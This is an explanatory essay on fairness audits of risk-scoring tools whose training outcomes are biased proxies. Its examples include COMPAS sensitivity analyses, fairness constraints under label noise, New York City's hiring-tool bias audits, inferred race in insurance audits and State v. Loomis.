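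Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated tool can equalise one kind of error across groups, such as false negatives, but that the result is no better than taking an existing tool and replacing some of its predictions at random.

The proofs are arithmetic, so they hold for whichever outcome an analyst counts. The Broward County data show unequal rates of new charges, and some or all of that difference could come from policing. This weakens an argument COMPAS's defenders could make from the proofs, that unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal reoffending. In the invented example, the recorded base rates are 10 and 5 percent, so no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards on the arrest records. The original tool satisfies both on actual offences, so the conflict comes entirely from police recording.

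This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, or that it would be if Black and white defendants reoffended equally often. Equal base rates make it possible to meet both standards, but a particular tool may still fail one or both. The true base rates could also be further apart than the recorded ones.

### How much hidden reoffending would change the verdict?

Fogliato and colleagues quantified this uncertainty with a *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how wrong an assumption can be before a conclusion changes. They assumed that Black defendants' records were complete and that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. The white reoffending rate would match the recorded rate for Black defendants if these uncaught reoffenders made up 12 percent of all white defendants.

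Most ways of distributing the 12 percent across high and low ratings made the racial gaps in error rates larger than ProPublica had measured. For white defendants, COMPAS had a measured false positive rate of 23 percent and a measured false negative rate of 48 percent. The gap in false positives would narrow only if the true white rate were above 23 percent, which requires that fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders had high ratings. The gap in false negatives would narrow only if the true white rate were below 48 percent, which requires that more than 52 percent of them had high ratings. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one of the gaps would stay as wide as measured or grow, however many white reoffenders were hidden.

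The evidence in COMPAS's favour was easier to overturn. If 7 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the tool would fail a standard calibration test whatever their scores. With a different test, 20 hidden reoffenders could be enough if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers allowed no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden, it took 30. The finding that the tool ranked both groups equally well was also shaky. If 12 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the AU-ROC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

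A finding of unfairness can be just as fragile. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers built a similar tool from the state's data and found the same pattern, but it would disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders were missing from the records. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the records could therefore be a mistake, and it would widen the gap in ratings between white and Black offenders.

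These are extreme cases, and the researchers expect real hidden reoffenders to be scattered across the scale. The assumption that the hidden reoffenders are white matters more. It fits the earlier evidence on drug arrests, but not the evidence on arrests for reported assaults and robberies. If both groups have hidden reoffenders, an analyst can't tell from the records even which group has the higher false negative rate without assuming how many hidden reoffenders there are and how the tool rated them.

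Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a causal diagram of how the data go wrong and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. A program then searches for the best and worst values a fairness measure could take under any pattern of error within that limit. It needs only each person's group, label and prediction. The method reproduced the earlier COMPAS results. With the added assumption that recording did not depend on a person's features, it gave an exact value for the false negative rate, as in the invented example. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind can give a false sense of security, and they recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

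They also examined 14 datasets often used to test fairness methods. In 69 percent of them the label was a proxy outcome. All 14 had a proxy outcome, missing people, or a policy that affected the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan, and most had all three. The researchers trained models to satisfy various fairness measures and calculated how unfair each model could really be. For one model, built on US census data, 5 percent wrong labels and 5 percent missing people were enough to allow the largest possible gap in error rates.

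A worst case shows what the data can't rule out, which may be far from what is likely. Worst cases are still useful for comparing measures. The measures most sensitive to errors in the recorded outcome were those that compare how often people with the same rating have the outcome, which was Northpointe's standard. The least sensitive was *demographic parity*, which requires the tool to give the same share of each group a high rating. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so errors in recording them can't affect it, but it also can't show whether any of the ratings are right.

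Mhasawade and colleagues ask when a result on the proxy also holds for the true outcome. Suppose the true outcome causes the record, and people with the same true outcome are equally likely to have a record in every group. If people with the same score then have different recorded rates in two groups, their true rates must differ too. Finding no difference in recorded rates is weaker evidence that the true rates are equal, because a noisy record can hide a real difference. If the chance that the same true outcome is recorded differs by group, which is the usual worry about arrests, neither conclusion is safe.

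### When fairness constraints repair a biased label

Developers can train a model to satisfy a fairness measure, a requirement known as a *fairness constraint*. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can improve accuracy when the labels are biased, although people often assume that it reduces accuracy.

Consider an employer whose records label candidates in group A correctly but mislabel some good candidates in group B as bad. Without a fairness constraint, a model trained on these records may learn to reject everyone in B. The *equal opportunity* constraint requires the model to accept the same share of recorded good candidates in both groups. Under this constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, where the labels are correct and rejecting good candidates counts as an error. If the mislabeling is random, the good candidates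 in B who keep their label are a representative sample of all good candidates in B, so the best possible model satisfies the constraint even on the faulty records.

The result needs the two groups to have the same true base rate and to be equally predictable. Random mislabeling must affect only good candidates in B. Let r be group B's share of the data, η the chance that the best possible prediction is wrong, and ν the chance that a good candidate in B has the wrong label. The constraint then recovers the best model if

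(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

If B makes up a quarter of the data and the best prediction is wrong 30 percent of the time, this works even when 80 percent of B's good candidates have the wrong label. If B makes up half of the data, the same errors lead to a model that rejects everybody. Sharma and Deshpande proved that the conditions for recovery are exact in this setting, and that the constraint still works when η varies from person to person, as long as η stays below a limit.

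Requiring equal false positive rates as well does not work, because a good candidate with the wrong label counts as a false positive when the model accepts her. Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity, but their main argument is about good candidates missing from the data. Wrong labels alone don't change the share of each group that the best model accepts, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that demographic parity withstands both kinds of label error it studied.

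Real records give some support for fairness constraints. Fogliato and colleagues applied two fairness-promoting methods to the COMPAS data and repeated their sensitivity analysis. With either method, true error rates could be equal if hidden reoffenders made up more than 8 percent of white defendants. With an ordinary model, the rates could not be equal for any distribution of hidden reoffenders making up as much as 20 percent of white defendants.

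If records can be wrong in both directions, the same constraint can do harm. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which a quarter of the labels are wrong for both good and bad candidates in group B, and the model can't see who belongs to which group. Without a constraint, the best model for the recorded data accepts all of the good candidates in A and two-thirds of those in B. With the constraint, it appears to accept half of the good candidates in each group, but it actually accepts half in A and still two-thirds in B, so the constraint harms group A without helping group B.

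Collecting more records from the disadvantaged group is a risky alternative. Ceccon and colleagues found that when that group's labels were biased, adding more of its members to the training data could make the model less fair to them. In some tests with relatively weak label bias, leaving the group out was better.

### When constraints harm the people they should protect

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes equal base rates, so it can't help determine whether a recorded difference is real. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show what a constraint does when the difference is real and the label is good. They used the combined diabetes label and assumed that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5 percent. A clinic that screened every patient above that threshold would screen 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients, because diabetes is more common among Asian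 patients at the same age and weight.

To screen the same share of each group, the clinic would have to screen white patients with a risk of at least about 1 percent, but Asian patients only if their risk was at least about 2.5 percent. An Asian patient with a 2 percent risk would miss a test that would probably help him, while a white patient with a 1.2 percent risk would have a test that probably wasn't worth doing. Equalising false negative rates has much the same effect. At the single cut-off, the clinic misses 1.7 percent of white patients and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients who have diabetes. It could bring both figures to 0.7 percent, but only by screening fewer high-risk Asian patients and more low-risk white ones.

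Some people may value equal rates on principle and accept the harm to patients. But for anyone who wants a constraint because of its effects on patients, the diabetes case is a strong argument against imposing one without knowing the true base rates. A health service can measure these rates with blood tests, but a court can't tell from its records whether a constraint would correct an error or create one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning" and says there is no perfect solution.

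### Would COMPAS be just without the disparity?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the debate has concentrated on the wrong question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants find hard to understand or challenge. Comparing groups can't settle whether the state should treat anyone this way. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions, including the judges, the rules and the chance to appeal. In his view, statistical measures are at best a sign that something may be wrong, and developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

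He credits the algorithmic fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. But he finds few cases in which correcting a disparity was an adequate remedy. He would rather ask, among other things, how much risk could justify detention at all. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is justified only for someone with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people.

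Narayanan is right that equal error rates wouldn't make detention just, but the answers to his questions still depend on the quality of the records. To apply Stevenson and Mayson's result, a judge needs to know a defendant's risk of committing a serious crime. If she has only scores calibrated to arrests, a score of 10 percent could mean a true risk of 20 percent for one defendant and 40 percent for another.

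## What an audit can and cannot find when the outcome is a proxy

An auditor who checks a model against the outcome it was trained on can measure how well it predicts that outcome, but not whether it should be predicting it. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost would have passed such a check. Researchers found the problem only when they compared its scores with medical records.

Guerdan and colleagues explain the limit by separating two steps. The first is choosing a measurement model, which is the assumption that links the proxy to the intended outcome. The second is training a model to predict the outcome as that assumption defines it. Testing the trained model on new cases checks only the second step, because those cases don't include the intended outcome either.

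Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, worry about regulators relying on audits that begin after an institution has chosen its target. Such an audit may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this bias laundering, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. The article is an opinion piece with the hospital algorithm as its main example, but the argument applies to any audit that counts errors only against the proxy. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to report who chose the target, which alternatives those people considered and why they thought the proxy represented the goal.

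### What an auditor needs to see

To detect a bad proxy, an auditor needs the model's scores, its inputs, its exact training objective and at least one other outcome for the same people. The objective has to be exact because "default" or "reoffending" can refer to several events over different periods. The inputs help explain why scores and outcomes diverge. The other outcome matters most, because without it the auditor has nothing to compare the proxy with.

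These four things are rarely in one place. The organisation that uses a tool normally has the scores, while the vendor knows the training objective and may keep the details secret. Somebody else often holds the data on the other outcome. A bank doesn't know which borrowers fell behind on rent to repay a loan, and a court has no hospital records of unreported assaults. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm had all four.

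Outsiders who study COMPAS have public data on its ratings and on new charges, but not the raw scores behind the ratings. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that public bodies use their contracts with vendors to secure access, including access to documentation, logs of changes and independent testing. An organisation's own auditors can usually see more, but they may report to the people who chose the target.

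### From a written aim to the oracle test

An auditor can begin by getting the intended outcome in writing. Coston and colleagues sketch questions for this in their 2022 paper on validity. The auditor first asks the people responsible what they would want to know from an oracle that could answer anything about the future. For a child-protection hotline, they might want to know whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The auditor then asks which outcomes the agency actually has data on, and for whom each is likely to differ from the oracle's answer.

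| Available outcome | Children with a recorded outcome | How it can differ from harm or neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Another call within six months | All children in reported cases | People may call about a safe child or fail to call about one in danger, and they call more often about poor families and families of colour at the same risk |
| Removal from home within two years | Mainly children whose cases the agency investigated | Removal depends on a social worker's judgement |

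Coston and colleagues deliberately avoid a yes-or-no checklist because they think a list of steps to complete before release encourages people to assume the model will be released, when the right answer may be not to build it. They present their questions as an outline that still needs to be developed with the people who would use it.

Once the aim is written down, the auditor can compare the scores with several outcomes, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. Rhema Vaithianathan and co-authors did this for the hotline tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores a child's risk of removal from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to need emergency or hospital treatment for an injury, so the researchers concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. This is useful evidence because an injury, unlike a removal, doesn't depend on a social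 worker's decision. It is weaker evidence about neglect, which may not cause an injury. An auditor would also need to compare injury rates across groups of children with the same score, since a proxy can work on average and still fail for one group.

Agreement between two outcomes is weak evidence that either is a good proxy if they share a flaw. A model that predicts rearrest will probably predict reconviction too, because courts can convict only people the police have caught.

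The *oracle test* is a thought experiment by Alexandra Chouldechova and co-authors that an auditor can use even without a second outcome. The auditor imagines an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries would remain. A court with such an oracle would know which defendants the police would arrest again. It still wouldn't know who would commit a crime without getting caught, whether an arrest would be for shoplifting or for assault, or whether supervision would have prevented it. More data and a better algorithm can't remove these worries. Ben Green and Yiling Chen used the same test to argue that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better policy when a decision involves other aims. The test is free, but the answers depend on who takes part, and they don't show how large each problem is.

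To estimate the size of a problem, an auditor can vary the assumed recording error and see how much it takes to change the audit's conclusion, as researchers did for people whose reoffending went unrecorded in the COMPAS data. This is useful only with outside evidence, such as a victim survey, about how much error is plausible. An auditor can also add errors to data with known outcomes and check whether a method still works. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design these errors around the problem their method addresses, which can make the method look more reliable than it would be in practice.

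### A British fraud model that predicted mistakes

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to look for welfare fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. Coston reports that the department instead used any inaccuracy in a claim as the outcome, so a claimant who lied about her savings got the same label as one who misread the form.

The oracle test reveals the problem immediately, but an audit that used the same label would count it as a success each time the model flagged an honest mistake. To find out how many flagged people had committed fraud, an auditor would need investigators to judge intent in a sample of cases, including some the model hadn't flagged.

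According to Coston, independent investigations later found that the model made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics. She cites two 2024 *Guardian* reports by Robert Booth. In the first, Booth reported that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for possible fraud and error.

Unequal errors and a poor label are separate faults. With equal error rates across age groups, the model would still detect inaccuracies rather than fraud. The department has a reason to look for honest mistakes, since they can also lead to wrong payments. If that is the aim, inaccuracy is a reasonable outcome to predict, but someone who misread a form needs a correction rather than a fraud investigation.

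### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Sometimes an auditor can't observe the intended outcome but can name something the model should not be predicting. An admissions model, for example, should predict who will do well on the course, not who is male. Coston's 2026 *falsification test* checks whether a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes, such as grades, better than an unacceptable one, such as gender.

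The test uses a *loss*, which is a penalty for a bad prediction. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A prediction of 90 percent has a loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The test has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome. This puts the predictions on a common scale.
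2. For each person in the rest of the data, calculate the loss for every outcome.
3. If there is one acceptable outcome, subtract its loss from the loss for the unacceptable one. If there are several, rank all the losses from smallest to largest and note where the unacceptable outcome comes.
4. Check whether the unacceptable outcome has larger losses than chance would explain. If it does, the model passes.

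The test assumes that the model predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as an acceptable one, and the auditor needs strong evidence to reject that assumption. This limits the chance of passing a bad model, but a good model may fail because the sample is too small, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive.

She first tried the test on law school data. The model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three outcomes, it had the largest loss for 45.7 percent of students and the smallest for 2.4 percent, so the model passed for gender. Race had the smallest loss for 91 percent of students, so the test could not establish that the model was predicting success rather than race.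 A second model, trained to make race hard to recover from its data, also did not pass.

The failure on race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. A model that knew nothing about race could give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white, and its average loss would be

0.93 × 0.07 + 0.07 × 2.66 = 0.25.

About half of the students have above-median grades, so a model with no information about the students has an average loss of 0.69 when predicting that outcome. A model would have to be extremely accurate to get the loss down to 0.25. Coston intends the first step to stop such differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it can't fully do so, because a lopsided outcome is still easier to predict. The pass for gender has the opposite weakness, because gender was fairly evenly split and most students passed the bar exam, so a model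 with no information about the students would probably have met the test's threshold too.

AU-ROC gives a clearer comparison because it doesn't depend on base rates. It was 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.76 for the bar exam, 0.89 for race and 0.50 for gender. The model separated white from non-white students much better than it separated students with high grades from those with low grades, and it predicted gender no better than chance. Coston's conclusions about this model therefore look right, although her test alone doesn't establish them.

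She then tested the COMPAS ratings, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable outcome and being under 25 and being Black as the unacceptable ones. Courts may have good reasons to consider age, but a tool that only identifies young defendants gives them no more information than a date of birth. The ratings did not pass for either unacceptable outcome. The result for age was not close, though base rates probably affected it too, since under-25s were a minority even among people with the highest ratings.

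COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race. The p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if COMPAS predicted race at least as well as rearrest, was 0.0255, and the limit was 0.025 because Coston was running two tests. If she had tested race alone, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The AU-ROC was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so the ratings predicted rearrest only slightly better than they predicted age or race.

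A pass would have shown only that the ratings predicted rearrest better than they predicted race, not that rearrest is a good measure of danger. The hospital algorithm might also pass if the auditor listed cost as acceptable and race as unacceptable. The test depends on someone first deciding that the acceptable outcomes are reasonable proxies.

Coston recommends that developers whose model fails collect more data and then reconsider what they are predicting. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would be a mistake, because one version may pass by luck.

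### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer has to publish a summary.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes what auditors must calculate. If a tool selects candidates, auditors calculate the share of each race and sex group that it selects. If it gives scores, they calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. They then divide each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an *impact ratio*. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

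None of these calculations uses an outcome, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the people a tool selects turn out to be good at the job. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1. The law allows artificial test data when there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so its results don't show how the tool treats people.

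Impact ratios, like demographic parity, don't use outcomes, so a biased label can't distort them. They can therefore expose a tool that has learned to reject women by training on a company's past decisions.

Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median is a poor way to audit a hiring tool when employers interview only the top scorers. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's measures, argues that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

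*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the name "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only one kind of bias against a few groups.

Even these limited audits are hard to find. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although almost all of them use software to track applicants. The rest may not have broken the law, since employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software needs an audit.

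About half of the audits (53 percent) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 83 percent lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they covered. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, k the number of them the tool selected, and x the number of applicants with no recorded group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its selection rate would be somewhere between

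k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x).

In the earlier example, if 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the rate for women could be anywhere from 27 percent (40 of 150) to 60 percent (90 of 150). With the men's rate still at 50 percent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 percent.

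Readers may also be unable to tell whether an audit covers the employer that published it, because auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

In 2025, the researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law. The New York State Comptroller then reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit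 of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate, says that state auditors found 17 possible violations in a review of 32 companies, while the department had found one.

By November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale expected it to become more aggressive in general (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). Stricter enforcement of the hiring law could produce more audits with fewer gaps, but auditors would still not have to check whether a tool identifies good workers.

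### When auditors have to guess people's race

New York's auditors leave out applicants whose race they don't know. Auditors of US lenders may not know anyone's race, because the law generally bars lenders from collecting it except for mortgages. They often infer it from names and addresses, the kind of proxy attributes they would object to in a lending model. Regulators relied on inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013 with Ally Bank, which had to pay $80 million. Colorado and New York have since considered similar methods for insurance.

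Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, examine what this does to the results. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, calculates

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area, and the sum covers all groups. Suppose, with only two groups, that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. If an area is home to 0.3 percent of all Black people and 0.1 percent of all white people, someone there with that surname has a 67 percent chance of being Black. An auditor who labels everyone with their most likely group will count all such people as Black, although a third of them are white.

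Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Among about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, it labeled 81 percent correctly. But 22 percent of the people it labeled Black were white, and it labeled 32 percent of Black voters as white.

These errors mix the groups that an auditor wants to compare. The researchers assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. If everyone had paid the average for their self-reported group, the people labeled Black would have paid $2.08 more than the white average, instead of $2.66, because some of them were white. The people labeled white would have paid $0.37 more than the white average because some belonged to other groups. The gap between the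 labeled groups would then have shrunk to $1.71.

| Race used in the comparison | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported | $2.66 |
| Inferred, if each person paid the average for their true group | $1.71 |
| Inferred, with the assigned premiums | $3.42 |

With the premiums the researchers had assigned, inferring race widened the gap instead, probably because both the method's mistakes and the premiums depend on where people live. A white person in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled Black, and also has that area's premium. After adjusting for age, gender, and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race. For Asian voters, inferring race reduced the unadjusted gap from $2.04 to $1.77, so an auditor can't correct the results by assuming that the method always exaggerates gaps.

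The premiums were averages for someone with a clean driving record and good credit, not what these voters paid. Among people of the same age and gender, premiums varied only by ZIP code, which probably made errors related to address matter more than they would in an insurer's own data. But studies of real mortgages have also found that using inferred race can make gaps look larger or smaller. In credit or policing, the recorded outcome may also depend on neighbourhood, so errors in the outcome can be related to errors in inferred race.

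Xin and colleagues advise regulators to treat results based on inferred race as a reason to investigate, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. Where the law permits, an insurer can ask customers for their race. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold that information and make the comparison without showing the insurer anyone's race.

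## Who answers for the choice of outcome

Even when an audit shows that a model predicts the wrong thing, it can be hard to find anyone who will answer for the choice. Often one organisation builds the model, another buys it, and an official who had no part in either decision uses the score.

### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he admitted trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores and mentioned that they classed him as high risk. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

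In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider them, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any sentencing report that includes the scores must carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores use group data to assess an individual, that no one has completed a check of the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have questioned how it rates minority offenders. Judges must also know that the company designed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing. The court noted that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the scores.

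The warnings given to judges don't mention that the tool predicts recorded offences, which depend partly on where the police are. If someone had asked who decided that recorded offences were a suitable outcome to use in sentencing, the company could truthfully have answered that it hadn't designed the tool for sentencing, the department that judges make the decisions, and the judge that the state had supplied the scores.

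The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that software tends to scatter accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision. Wang and colleagues point out that government agencies add to the problem when they buy a tool without recognising that they are handing policy decisions to its developers. A court that adopts a tool built elsewhere also relies on data it didn't choose, in a place the developers didn't choose. Their paper describes how this can go wrong. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so a cut-off based on those data leads courts to detain too many people.

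To decide whom to question, it helps to know whether the outcome was a poor measure of a good aim or the aim itself was questionable. The textbook chapter applies this distinction to the hospital programme that predicted cost. If the aim was to help the sickest patients, the people who chose the label made a mistake they could correct. If the aim was only to save money, the managers should have to defend it.

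### Do officials correct for a score's limits?

Vendors often say that a score only informs the person who makes the decision, as Optum did about its health-care algorithm. This defence works only if that person notices the score's faults and corrects for them. Doctors who reviewed candidates for the hospital programme corrected only a small part of the bias.

Researchers seldom hear these decisions being made. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of child-protection meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk of less than 5 percent, and a score of 20 meant 35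 percent. The team discussed the case first, then looked at the score and made a final decision on whether to investigate.

When the score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. Caseworkers mostly ignored mid-range scores. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away, and the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned not to open a case about alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Overall, the researchers found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate.

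The caseworkers complained that the tool relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as alcohol, and lacked context. Some of this was right, since the tool used nothing from the new report, not even a description of an injury. They were wrong about other things, such as expecting parents' criminal records, which the tool didn't use, to raise the score. Several admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't understand what the scores meant.

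All three types of complaint that the researchers identified were about the inputs, not about using removal from home as a proxy for harm, even though removal depends on the agency's own decisions. A team that overrules a score because of a missing detail may avoid an error caused by the proxy, but only by chance.

The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them. Staff elsewhere have acted on risk scores, which the Douglas County teams mostly explained away. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave those children more services, with little change for lower-risk cases. An agency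 therefore can't assume that its staff will catch a badly chosen outcome, or that they will ignore it.

### What a refused borrower learns

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, says that a lender can't simply tell her that she failed to reach its minimum score. If the lender used a credit score from her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the main factors that hurt it. Lawyers call these disclosures *adverse-action notices*.

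Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and sends her a notice giving two reasons: she has used most of her available credit, and she has applied for new credit three times this year. She can check both facts, correct a mistake, or wait a few months and try again. But the reasons only explain why the bank's estimate of R(X), the risk of the recorded event, was high. The bank doesn't have to state in the notice what that event was, or why it is a good reason to refuse a loan.

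More detail about the calculation wouldn't fill this gap. The textbook chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and those that are arbitrary because they lack a good reason. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes may apply the rule perfectly and explain every choice truthfully, but the runners would still have a complaint, because shoe colour isn't a good reason to pick a runner.

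A lender has a better reason than the coach, since arrears cost it money. But a true explanation can still accompany a bad decision. At the British lender that rewarded staff for avoiding early defaults, an examiner could have correctly told an older applicant that people like her had a high risk of defaulting early. Yet the company would have made more money, on average, from older applicants at the margin than from younger ones, so refusing her would have been a mistake even by its own standards.

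A convincing explanation can also make such mistakes harder to notice. As Joshua Kroll (2018) notes in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, a system that can explain its answers can explain the wrong ones too, and people tend to trust answers from a machine. An explanation of one decision also can't show how a system treats a whole group.

A lender could state in the notice that it had estimated the applicant's chance of falling 90 days behind on any debt within two years. She could then argue that this was the wrong test for her, perhaps because she is often paid late but always catches up. For the argument to help her, the lender would also need an employee with the authority to consider it.

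### Kroll's argument that someone can always explain

Kroll's main argument is against the idea that some computer systems are impossible to understand, so that nobody can fairly answer for them. It has four steps:

1. People build software for a purpose, and they make choices and assumptions to serve that purpose.
2. Before they use it, the people in control decide that it is good enough for the purpose, so they have reasons for thinking so.
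3. They can state those reasons, and outsiders can examine them, even if nobody can trace how the software reached a particular result.
4. If the people affected can't find out why a system works as it does, this is therefore the result of a choice by the people in control, and they are responsible for it.

He draws on fields such as aviation, where engineers write a case meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system is safe. For software that makes important decisions about people, he wants to know who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. For the hospital algorithm, the questions would be who chose total cost, whether they considered avoidable cost or chronic conditions, and why they thought cost reflected need. Answering these questions doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings.

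The argument is strongest when a developer says that a model is too complex to explain. Complexity can hide how the inputs produce a score, but a person chose the label, which is usually one column of a table.

The second step is the weakest, because the people in control may have no reasons for their choice that they could disclose. Kroll himself says that poorly documented development is "remarkably common", and that teams too often apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture. The grade threshold of 3.0 that one data scientist borrowed from other teams may be an example. If nobody on those teams had asked whether 3.0 was a good measure of success, they would have had no reasoning to record.

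Kroll answers that using an inadequate system is malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every result of a treatment, but society still holds them to a standard of care. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because he has shown only that developers ought to be able to justify the outcome they chose, not that they always can. The weaker claim is still enough to hold someone responsible, because a developer with no justification for a label has already fallen below the standard.

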